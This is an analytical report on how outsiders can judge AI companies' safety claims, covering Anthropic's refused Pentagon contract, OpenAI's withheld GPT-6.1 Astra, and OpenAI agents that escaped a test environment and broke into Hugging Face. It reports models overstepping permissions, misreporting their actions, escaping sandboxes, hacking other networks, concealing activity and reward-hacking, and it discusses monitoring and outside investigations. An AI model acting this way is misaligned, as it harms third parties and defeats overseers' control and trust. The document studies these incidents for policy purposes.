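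Anthropic also had reasons to refuse that had little to do with the two uses. It presents itself as the careful AI company, and some of its staff joined for that reason, so it could have lost employees and damaged its reputation by giving way. Hegseth accused it of "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael said in his memorandum that it was exploiting the negotiations for public relations. The emails give little support to these accusations. They were courteous throughout, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But Anthropic could have benefited from refusing even if it was sincere. If it expected to gain more in loyalty than it lost in contracts, a less serious company with the same staff and customers would also have refused.

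The refusal's value as evidence depends on the loss Anthropic expected on 26 February, which was probably smaller than the loss it suffered. Anthropic had reason to doubt Hegseth's threat, because it was unprecedented, he had also threatened the opposite, to treat Claude as essential to national security, and the two sides were still exchanging drafts. But he had described the penalty to Amodei in person two days earlier, and Anthropic could have avoided at least the immediate danger by signing. The refusal is therefore fairly strong evidence that Anthropic cared about these two uses.

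The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* objects that a supplier should not become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a serious argument about who should set the limits, and it gives the Pentagon a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do. But it does not make the refusal weaker evidence of what Anthropic cares about, or justify banning unrelated companies from doing business with Anthropic.

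The refusal is much weaker evidence of how Anthropic handles other risks. Both bans concern what a customer does with a model, so they don't show how well Anthropic tests for help with biological weapons, protects its models from theft or would notice that a model was deceiving it. On the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic loosened its main safety policy by withdrawing its promise to pause development. It had been working on that change for a year, so the timing is probably a coincidence. But the change still counts against treating the refusal, which came the same week, as proof of general caution.

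Even within military work, the bans were narrow. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because today's models are unreliable, so it could change its position when they improve. It objected to mass surveillance only when the targets were Americans. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president. Amodei then assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

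*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had each agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, told Biddle that the companies' engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. To a critic who objects to all such work, Anthropic's refusal shows only which military work the company would not do.

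The contracts also required the companies to forecast the risks of their own future models for the Pentagon. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this arrangement was based on the dubious claim that such companies are skilled at forecasting risk. The requirement also meant that even the Pentagon, with its resources, relied partly on its suppliers to learn how dangerous their products might become.

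### OpenAI's withheld model

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release. The company confirmed this the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within its permissions, and the other tested how it reported its own actions. A model that oversteps its instructions and then misreports what it did is especially hard to supervise.

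Outsiders could confirm that OpenAI had withheld a model and that a named executive had given specific reasons. They could not test the model, so they had to trust OpenAI about the results and the standard it had applied. They could not tell whether OpenAI had set a pass mark in advance or decided after seeing the scores.

It was also hard to see how much OpenAI lost by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two related models only a week before the cancellation. It therefore had new products to sell, although 6.1 was expected to be much better at working without human help. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so OpenAI went without an improved flagship for a month or two. That is a real loss in such a competitive market, but much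 smaller than the one Anthropic risked.

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. This claim is even harder to check, because nobody outside the company knows when it would otherwise have released the models. Gangwar described OpenAI's pace in September as "breakneck".

A less serious company could easily have made the same decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers do not want a coding assistant that uses applications without permission and hides what it did. OpenAI's models had also broken into another company's systems that summer, and California's attorney general was investigating. Another such incident could have harmed OpenAI far more than a few weeks' delay. The withheld model is therefore weaker evidence of OpenAI's values than the refused contract is of Anthropic's.

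OpenAI's September decision is better evidence of how it manages catastrophic risk, because the decision concerns the company's own testing. If OpenAI's account is accurate, staff ran a test, got a bad result, and the company changed its plans, which is substantive risk management. In February, OpenAI had interpreted an ambiguous safeguard in its own framework in the way that allowed it to release GPT-5.3-Codex. The September decision suggests that the company had become more cautious about this kind of risk, though not necessarily about others.

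In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) thinks OpenAI deserves "a fair bit of credit" for the decision, particularly since it had recently paused development of other models over similar concerns. Such credit does not give outsiders any say in OpenAI's next decision, and Jackson also argues that a private company should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

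The credit also partly makes up for the harm that candour can do to a company's reputation. OpenAI could have cancelled the model without explaining why, and its explanation led to headlines that the model lied and cheated. But if companies earn a lot of praise for cancelling models over safety concerns, a company whose model is merely disappointing has a reason to give safety as the explanation.

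OpenAI could make its explanation easier to believe by publishing the scores of GPT-6 Astra, 6.1 and 6.2 on the same two tests, along with the standard it required. A company that had invented the safety problem would then also have to invent the results, which could bring a penalty under SB 53.

### Rewards and punishments in models of an AI race

The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and several co-authors have studied whether rewarding careful developers or punishing careless ones does more for safety. They use evolutionary game theory, which models how behaviour spreads when players copy whoever is doing better. The main paper on incentives is *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021).

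In the paper's model, pairs of developers race for a large prize. In each round, a careful developer pays for safety precautions and advances one step, while a careless one skips them and advances s steps, where s is greater than 1. The first to finish wins, and a tie splits the prize. A careless developer has probability p of losing its winnings in a disaster. A careful developer can give up some of its own speed to penalise a careless rival by slowing it down, or to reward another careful developer by speeding it up.

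When the prize is much larger than the other costs and benefits, developers as a group earn more from care than from carelessness if

p > 1 − 1/s.

But care spreads through the population only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

The 3 comes from competition. A careless developer beats a careful one, and developers of the same type tie. In a field divided equally between the two types, the careless type therefore collects three times as large a share of the prizes, before accounting for its speed and the risk of disaster. If careless developers are also twice as fast, developers would all be better off being careful once the risk exceeds 50%, but carelessness still takes over unless the risk exceeds 83%.

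Punishment can make care spread in this middle range by slowing careless developers. It backfires when the risk is low, because it can force everyone to be careful where the group would have gained more from speed, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. In several of their scenarios, rewards avoid this problem because speeding up careful developers makes care more productive. But this calculation includes only the developers' own gains and losses. If the public bears much of the harm from a disaster, punishment will be excessive less often than it is in the model.

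The paper also assumes that developers can see whether a rival took precautions, so no developer is rewarded or penalised by mistake. A simplified version of the model, in which outsiders rather than rivals add or subtract half a step per round, shows how much this matters. As long as careless developers remain faster, care spreads when p exceeds 1 minus the careful speed divided by three times the careless speed.

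| What outsiders do | Careful speed | Careless speed | Risk above which care spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 83% |
| Speed up careful developers | 1.5 | 2 | 75% |
| Slow careless developers | 1 | 1.5 | 78% |
| Speed up both | 1.5 | 2.5 | 80% |
| Slow both | 0.5 | 1.5 | 89% |
| Slow careful developers only | 0.5 | 2 | 92% |

Outsiders who punish every developer equally do worse than if they had done nothing, because losing half a step hurts a slow developer more than a fast one. (A penalty that took the same percentage of each developer's speed would make no difference.) For the same reason, rewarding every developer equally helps slightly here, though less than rewarding only careful ones. The last row resembles what happened to Anthropic, if one accepts that its two bans were a form of care. A government penalised Anthropic, which insisted on the bans, and gave contracts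 to companies that accepted the government's terms.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) consider a gentler system in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Developers choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement, and only those who sign and then break it are penalised. This leads to good outcomes at every level of risk in the short races the paper models, but real commitments have been easier to revise than the binding agreements it assumes.

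*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) considers a government that wants to encourage auditing but cannot tell good auditors from poor ones. Paying auditors mainly for catching violations can fail. If companies behave well whenever they face a good auditor, auditors have few violations to catch and lose their reason to invest in better methods. The paper recommends paying auditors by default and withholding payment when evidence emerges that they missed something they should have found. For the rarest and worst risks, that evidence might emerge only after a disaster.

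## Disclosure and outside investigation after the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Companies usually want people to know when they refuse a contract or withhold a model, but they have reasons to keep quiet when their safeguards fail, and they often hold most of the evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. No law required OpenAI to report this, but it disclosed its role and let outside researchers examine the agents' records on terms that it largely set.

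### Who disclosed what

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and published an account on 16 July, before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company began investigating after a security alert on 19 July. On 20 July it linked its own tests to the break-in and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public.

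On 16 July, OpenAI did not yet know about the break-in, so it was not hiding it. It did have earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents breaking their restrictions, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how serious this was. OpenAI also had software that monitored models' written reasoning during many training runs, but did not use it on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. A duty to disclose the break-in would have had no effect until OpenAI noticed it.

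Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar cases within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described these together with disclosures by OpenAI and British government researchers. In each disclosure, models taking cybersecurity tests had tried to cheat by going outside the test, and some had broken into other companies' networks.

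| Developer | What it had disclosed by early August 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Hugging Face break-in and, a day earlier, an unreleased model that left its test environment and posted to the website GitHub |
| Anthropic | An early Mythos model that escaped an isolated system when a researcher challenged it to, then went further than asked; further cases after OpenAI's announcement |
| Meta | A similar escape, days after OpenAI's announcement |
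| Google DeepMind, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers | Nothing comparable when KQED compiled its list in late July |

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* is the source for the last row and the earlier cases. It warns that silence does not mean nothing happened. Meta was also on KQED's list of silent companies until it made its own disclosure. Ranking developers by the number of incidents they had admitted would put OpenAI and Anthropic at the bottom, possibly below companies that had worse incidents and never looked for them.

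OpenAI's announcement of 21 July is only weak evidence of candour. Hugging Face had already published its account and gone to the FBI, so investigators might well have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway. OpenAI's report of 26 August is better evidence, because in it the company admitted that it had missed warnings since May and that the agents had also taken over part of its own research systems, which Hugging Face could not have discovered. But journalists had already learned of some earlier warnings from people familiar with the company, so OpenAI was under some outside pressure when it made these admissions too.

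### Why California's reporting rule did not apply

SB 53 requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Fortune, 2026). Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports.

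The reason is the Act's definition of an incident. KQED summarises the rule as covering incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a guide by the law firm Skadden, lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight among the kinds of conduct that can count as catastrophic. But the Act requires a catastrophe to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody has suggested that the Hugging Face attack caused harm near that scale.

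One part of the definition requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It exempts tests designed to elicit such behaviour, and KQED takes OpenAI's test to be exempt. That is debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking of assigned targets, not deception of OpenAI. A regulator that wanted a report could have argued that the exemption did not apply, but it would also have had to show the increase in risk.

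The final text of the law has a narrower focus than its supporters had described. A press release from the office of the bill's author, on the California State Senate website, gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what developers would have to report. The findings at the start of the Act, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), describe incident reporting as a way to help monitor "post-deployment impacts", but OpenAI's main model was an internal one that it never meant to release.

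A report to the state would not necessarily have informed the public either. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that these reports are exempt from California's public records law. The law's text, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, also bars Cal OES from including trade secrets, or details that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity, in its own reports to the legislature. Large developers must also regularly send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. These summaries cover possible future harms, so they do not replace incident reports. California requires companies to disclose certain data breaches that they suffer, but KQED found no comparable public duty for a developer whose model causes one.

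When OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, it proposed requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. This would address a weakness in the current deadline, which starts only when a company discovers an incident and so never applies to a company that does not look for them. But OpenAI wanted to limit the rule to conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. That would have covered the attack on Hugging Face but apparently not the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own research systems, which was at least as clear a sign that the company had lost control of the agents.

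The Next Web also reports journalist Pranav Dixit's cynical interpretation that OpenAI can advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. This may be partly right, but the proposal would still have made another such incident harder to overlook. Its timing was poor because the legislative session was about to end.

### What disclosure cost OpenAI

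On 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he had asked OpenAI for compensation in the form of $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, and for details of the attack so that others could study it (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). The day before, OpenAI had promised a technical report but had not said when it would publish it, according to Fortune (2026). On 3 August, Delangue called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose such attacks.

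That day, the attorneys general of fifteen states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they said that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They asked the company to preserve eleven categories of records, including any about earlier break-ins by its models and any about safety concerns raised by staff. They demanded that it protect whistleblowers, and asked it to stop all internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it could run them safely.

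Preserving records and protecting whistleblowers should make the truth more likely to come out. The demand to stop testing could do harm as well as good. OpenAI ran the tests to learn how dangerous its models were and which safeguards they needed before release, so a company that tested less would have had less to answer for. The attorneys general did allow testing to resume once OpenAI could do it responsibly, and objecting to a dangerous, poorly contained test is reasonable. But they quoted OpenAI's announcement to specify which tests it should stop, so other companies may decide to describe their tests in less detail.

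California was not among the fifteen states, but it has gone further. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened his formal investigation in September and served the subpoena at the end of that month, according to the California Department of Justice. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* connects the subpoena with OpenAI's disclosure of more cases of agents misbehaving. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly about to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

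California sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports the state's claim that the lack of safeguards led to the attack. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety. The case is only weeks old, so these remain allegations.

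The effect on other companies will depend on what the court penalises. If OpenAI has to pay for making false claims about its safeguards, other companies will have more reason to be candid about theirs. If the amount it pays depends mainly on how much it revealed after the attack, they will have a reason to reveal less. The court cannot separate the two completely, because what OpenAI published in August may help to show that its earlier claims were wrong.

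### When disclosure pays

An invented example shows why a self-interested company might keep an incident secret. Let D be what the company loses by disclosing it, d the probability that somebody will otherwise find out, and P the penalty if they do, including lost trust and any fine for concealment. The company discloses only if

D < d × P.

If the company has a 10% chance of being found out and the penalty is $100 million, staying silent costs it $10 million on average, so it will disclose only if disclosure costs less than that. Suppose disclosure would cost $30 million in lawsuits and lost customers. Outsiders could change the company's decision by making discovery more likely, making disclosure cheaper, or both.

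| Change | Chance of discovery | Cost of disclosing | Average cost of silence | What the company does | What an incident costs it on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $30 million | $10 million | Stays silent | $10 million |
| Likelier discovery | 40% | $30 million | $40 million | Discloses | $30 million |
| Protection for those who report | 10% | $8 million | $10 million | Discloses | $8 million |
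| Some of each | 20% | $15 million | $20 million | Discloses | $15 million |

Both remedies bring the incident into the open, but they affect prevention differently. The last column also shows the most that a self-interested company would spend to avoid one incident. Likelier discovery triples this amount, while protection reduces it by a fifth. Protection is usually quicker and cheaper to arrange, because outsiders do not have to build a way to detect incidents. But it does nothing when the chance of discovery is zero, because even a slightly embarrassing disclosure is then worse for the company than silence.

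Outsiders could also raise the penalty, which would have to exceed $300 million in this case. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, so even if discovery were certain, the fine alone would give a company reason to disclose only if disclosing cost less than $1 million.

The chance of discovery varies widely between incidents. It was high for the attack on Hugging Face because the victim noticed. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, probably only its own staff could have found out. A company can also reduce the chance of discovery by monitoring less, which leaves fewer records that could leak. Any rule that penalises companies only for concealing incidents they know about should therefore also require them to monitor for incidents.

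### What aviation protects

American aviation has protected people who report mistakes for decades. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching an airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the programme in 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

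Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send NASA confidential accounts of mistakes and hazards. NASA removes identifying details and circulates the lessons. In return, the FAA does not use the reports to punish people. If it learns of a reported violation in some other way, it waives the fine or licence suspension.

This immunity applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person is unfit to hold a licence. The person must also have reported within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it, and the FAA must not have found them in violation of its rules during the previous five years. Even when the immunity applies, the FAA can record the violation. Protection works best when there is a real chance of discovery. The immunity is valuable to pilots partly because controllers and radar may catch them anyway,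 which is consistent with the calculation above.

A similar system for AI would have suited the warnings in late May, when a team saw agents breaking their restrictions but no outsider is known to have been harmed. It would probably not have covered the break-in itself, which harmed another company. Other developers could have used the information about the May warnings. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) notes that other companies' agents have also found unauthorised ways to communicate.

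NASA's system is hard to copy exactly because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one had sent an anonymous report. It also mainly protects individuals, whereas disclosing an AI incident largely harms the company. A separate FAA programme for companies may be a better model. An airline can avoid a fine by reporting its own violation before the FAA finds out, as long as the airline then corrects the cause. Under a comparable rule, OpenAI could have qualified in May, but it would have struggled to qualify for the Hugging Face attack because the victim had already gone to the FBI.

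### The terms of the outside investigation

The most useful evidence about the attack was OpenAI's records of what its agents did and reasoned. OpenAI invited three researchers to examine these records, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems. The researchers agreed on the terms on 29 July and published their findings on 26 August, alongside OpenAI's own report.

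The researchers were due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but spent six over three visits because the first sets of data were inadequate. They began with about 80 records of individual agents' work. OpenAI then added about 200 more, and delivered the full collection of the agents' messages late on the last day of the first visit. METR wrote in its first draft that it could not draw confident conclusions.

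On 3 August, METR proposed that OpenAI provide a broader set of data, but offered to go ahead without it if the report could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead, saying that assembling all the data would take much longer. During the second visit, METR traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and found that the records it had covered only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI repeated this check on a larger sample and estimated the share at roughly 30%. It then invited the researchers back and gave them about 1,200 records, some of which they already had. These covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

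METR revised its report substantially after each visit. Part of its answer on whether the agents had concealed their actions came only from the third set of data. If it had published after the planned two days, its account would have been much less complete. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the researchers back, since a company that only wanted to mention an outside review could have accepted the first draft. METR's openness about the gaps also helped, because the investigation would have looked weak if published with them.

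The limits on what the researchers could ask were more serious. OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to an internal system that day, and the end date because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. METR found support for the end date in its own data but was not allowed to investigate whether the start date was right. The period excluded the activity in May and the days after 13 July, when agents went further into OpenAI's own systems.

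The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they collaborated and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the incident. That question is fair, but a developer would find it more comfortable to blame the test than its own training or supervision.

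METR could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, OpenAI's internal investigation or its plans to prevent a recurrence. It also did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, which it had not seen before publication. METR's investigation therefore gave outsiders much better evidence about the agents than about the company. Outsiders judging how OpenAI manages risk would most want to know why the warning in May did not reach the right people and whether the company had fixed the problem.

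Outsiders have only OpenAI's word that it changed how it trains and tests its models, and the outside investigation provides no evidence that it did. OpenAI says it paused some training, kept its largest planned run on hold and now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. Staff who receive the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These would be substantive changes, and OpenAI says they have cost it a good deal and delayed its research.

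OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private version contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to 30, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it trained and used the main model. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. On the day of publication, Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

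METR took no fee, but it used free access to OpenAI's models that it valued at about $400,000. The records were far too long for three people to read, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, did most of the analysis. METR found that these agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it. It could not question the other model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

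METR also relies on good relationships with AI companies, and says in a footnote that it knew its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns influenced how it drafted, edited and redacted the report, and it changed the emphasis and tone in places after comments from OpenAI. METR stands by its substantive conclusions and says that OpenAI was very forthcoming. Its caution was sensible, since a harsh report could make the next company less willing to disclose an incident. But an investigator that needs to be invited back may describe a company's failings more gently.

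### Regular assessments and inquiries after incidents

METR's pilot *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, avoided some of these problems. Four developers, including OpenAI, gave METR access before a particular incident had put any of them under pressure. METR could also compare the developers, whereas the August investigation did not show whether OpenAI's rivals had the same weaknesses.

The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies during the pilot. METR also found that agents often violated constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. This warning came about two months before OpenAI's agents behaved the same way in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had taken part in the pilot, yet it ran the July tests without the monitoring it used elsewhere. Taking part in an assessment is evidence that a company will let outsiders look, but not that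 it will act on what they find.

An assessment that covers four companies in a month also cannot study each incident in depth. To fill this gap, METR proposed on 28 July, a day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, that companies keep systematic records of cases where agents clearly acted against the intentions of developers or users, and that independent investigators look for the root causes of the most serious ones. The investigators would ask what had motivated the agents, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and could correct it.

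OpenAI's agreement covered the agents' reasoning but nothing else on that list. OpenAI published its own explanation of how training had contributed, and acknowledged that some runs had rewarded increasingly complex cheating. This admission is unflattering and probably true, but no outsider could look for causes that the company had missed or preferred not to mention.

Combining the two approaches would make concealment riskier. If an assessor regularly inspected each company's incident records, staff could expect questions about any serious incident and about a suspiciously short list. The assessor could then choose which incidents needed a full inquiry and which dates each inquiry should cover. The records would need some protection, because otherwise a company that recorded every incident would give regulators and litigants more material than one that recorded few, and would have a reason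 to stop recording them.

Both the pilot and the proposal also depend on companies' consent. The pilot did not include xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer, and none of these companies had disclosed a comparable incident by late July.

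## OpenAI's exit agreements and what employees can reveal

METR could study OpenAI's agents only because OpenAI invited it in, and it could examine only the questions OpenAI had agreed to. Employees already know whether a test was thorough, whether a manager overruled a warning and whether a promised safeguard exists. Some of the earlier warnings about OpenAI's agents reached journalists through people familiar with the company.

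Staff can also see whether a company keeps promises about its resources. In 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. Outsiders could not check how OpenAI allocated its computing power. In May 2024 the team's two leaders left and OpenAI disbanded it, NBC Los Angeles reported. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". How often outsiders hear such things depends on what employees stand to lose by speaking, and that same month outsiders learned that OpenAI had threatened employees with large financial losses if they spoke.

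### Equity in exchange for silence

Technology companies often pay staff largely in equity, meaning shares or similar stakes. Equity vests once an employee meets the conditions for owning it, usually by staying for a set time, and companies do not normally take back vested equity. OpenAI told departing employees that they had to sign a release to keep theirs. The release contained a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company.

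Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed the practice. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, a commentary that quotes Piper's articles, reports that the ban on criticism lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement violated it. In two cases, the former employee had seven days to decide whether to sign. According to Business Insider, a California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

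Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. According to Gizmodo, documents leaked to Vox a few days later showed that he and other executives had signed papers containing such terms. Altman's signature was on one dated April 2023. This does not prove that he knew, since people do sign long legal documents without reading every clause. One of twelve former employees who asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later alleged that Altman had lied to staff about the provision (Fortune, 2025). That person had since moved to Anthropic, a competitor.

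OpenAI reversed the policy on 23 May 2024, about a week after Vox's first article. It told former employees that they would keep their vested equity whether or not they had signed, and it dropped the clause from its standard paperwork. It also released people from existing promises not to criticise the company, unless the company had promised the same in return. Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described the release as covering a majority of past employees. The change was substantive, since OpenAI gave up a legal power and the people it released could confirm it, but it came only after the practice had become public.

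The clause could discourage former employees from criticising OpenAI even if the company never took anyone's equity, and it also made their silence less informative. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in ten people who leave a careful company would publicly criticise its safety work, compared with six in ten who leave a careless one. An observer who thinks a company has a 40% chance of being careful should raise that estimate to 60% after seeing somebody leave without complaint. If an agreement silences 95% of the would-be critics, the same departure raises the estimate to only about 41%. A careful company that uses such agreements loses the credit it would have got from employees who had nothing bad to say.

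### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and only weak duties to share what they know, so employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Ordinary whistleblower law gave them little protection, because it covers reports of illegal acts and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

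The letter asked companies for four commitments:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate by interfering with vested equity or other benefits
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise
- to support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets
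- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

The signatories limited their last request. They accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process, if the company has one, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily. William Saunders, who signed the letter, distinguished trade secrets from confidential information in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. Trade secrets are details that would help a competitor copy a system. Confidential information is a much larger category, which includes internal discussions and facts about safety systems that give nobody a commercial advantage. A company that treats the two alike can use its legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets to hide other confidential information.

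The signatures are evidence of how free people felt to speak. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name.

### Which employees California protects

SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, also has a chapter on whistleblowers that only partly meets the letter's requests. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" for reporting certain things to certain people, or from using contracts to prevent those reports.

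A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This clearly includes someone who tests models for dangerous abilities, but it may leave out an engineer who trains models and notices that a test result is wrong. The definition does not mention contractors or former employees. Covered employees may report a violation of the Act. They may also report a lawful activity if they have reasonable cause to believe that it poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is the same as in the rest of the Act.

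This protection is broader than companies' duty to report incidents, which mostly requires actual harm and did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. An employee needs only good grounds for thinking that a catastrophe is a real possibility. Someone at OpenAI who saw agents breaking their restrictions in May 2026 could have argued that a catastrophe was a real possibility, though a court might have disagreed.

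California's general whistleblower law still protects employees outside the covered group when they report illegal conduct. SB 53 makes that law more useful, because it is now illegal for a large developer to ignore its own framework. Employees are the people most likely to know whether developers are complying with SB 53. Mission Local reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

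Under SB 53, the permitted recipients are the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's own superiors, and covered colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list excludes journalists, the public and outside researchers such as METR. The law would therefore have barred OpenAI from using its exit agreement to stop a covered employee going to the attorney general, but apparently not from using it to forbid public criticism.

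Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Employees can use it if they believe in good faith that there is a danger or a violation, which is an easier standard to meet than reasonable cause. Each month, the company must tell the person who made the report how its investigation is going and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except for any who are accused in the report.

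If a covered employee sues over retaliation, the law makes the case easier to win than an ordinary one. The employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. Courts can award legal fees and can block the punishment while the case continues. When deciding whether to block it, they must consider how the punishment would affect other employees who might speak up.

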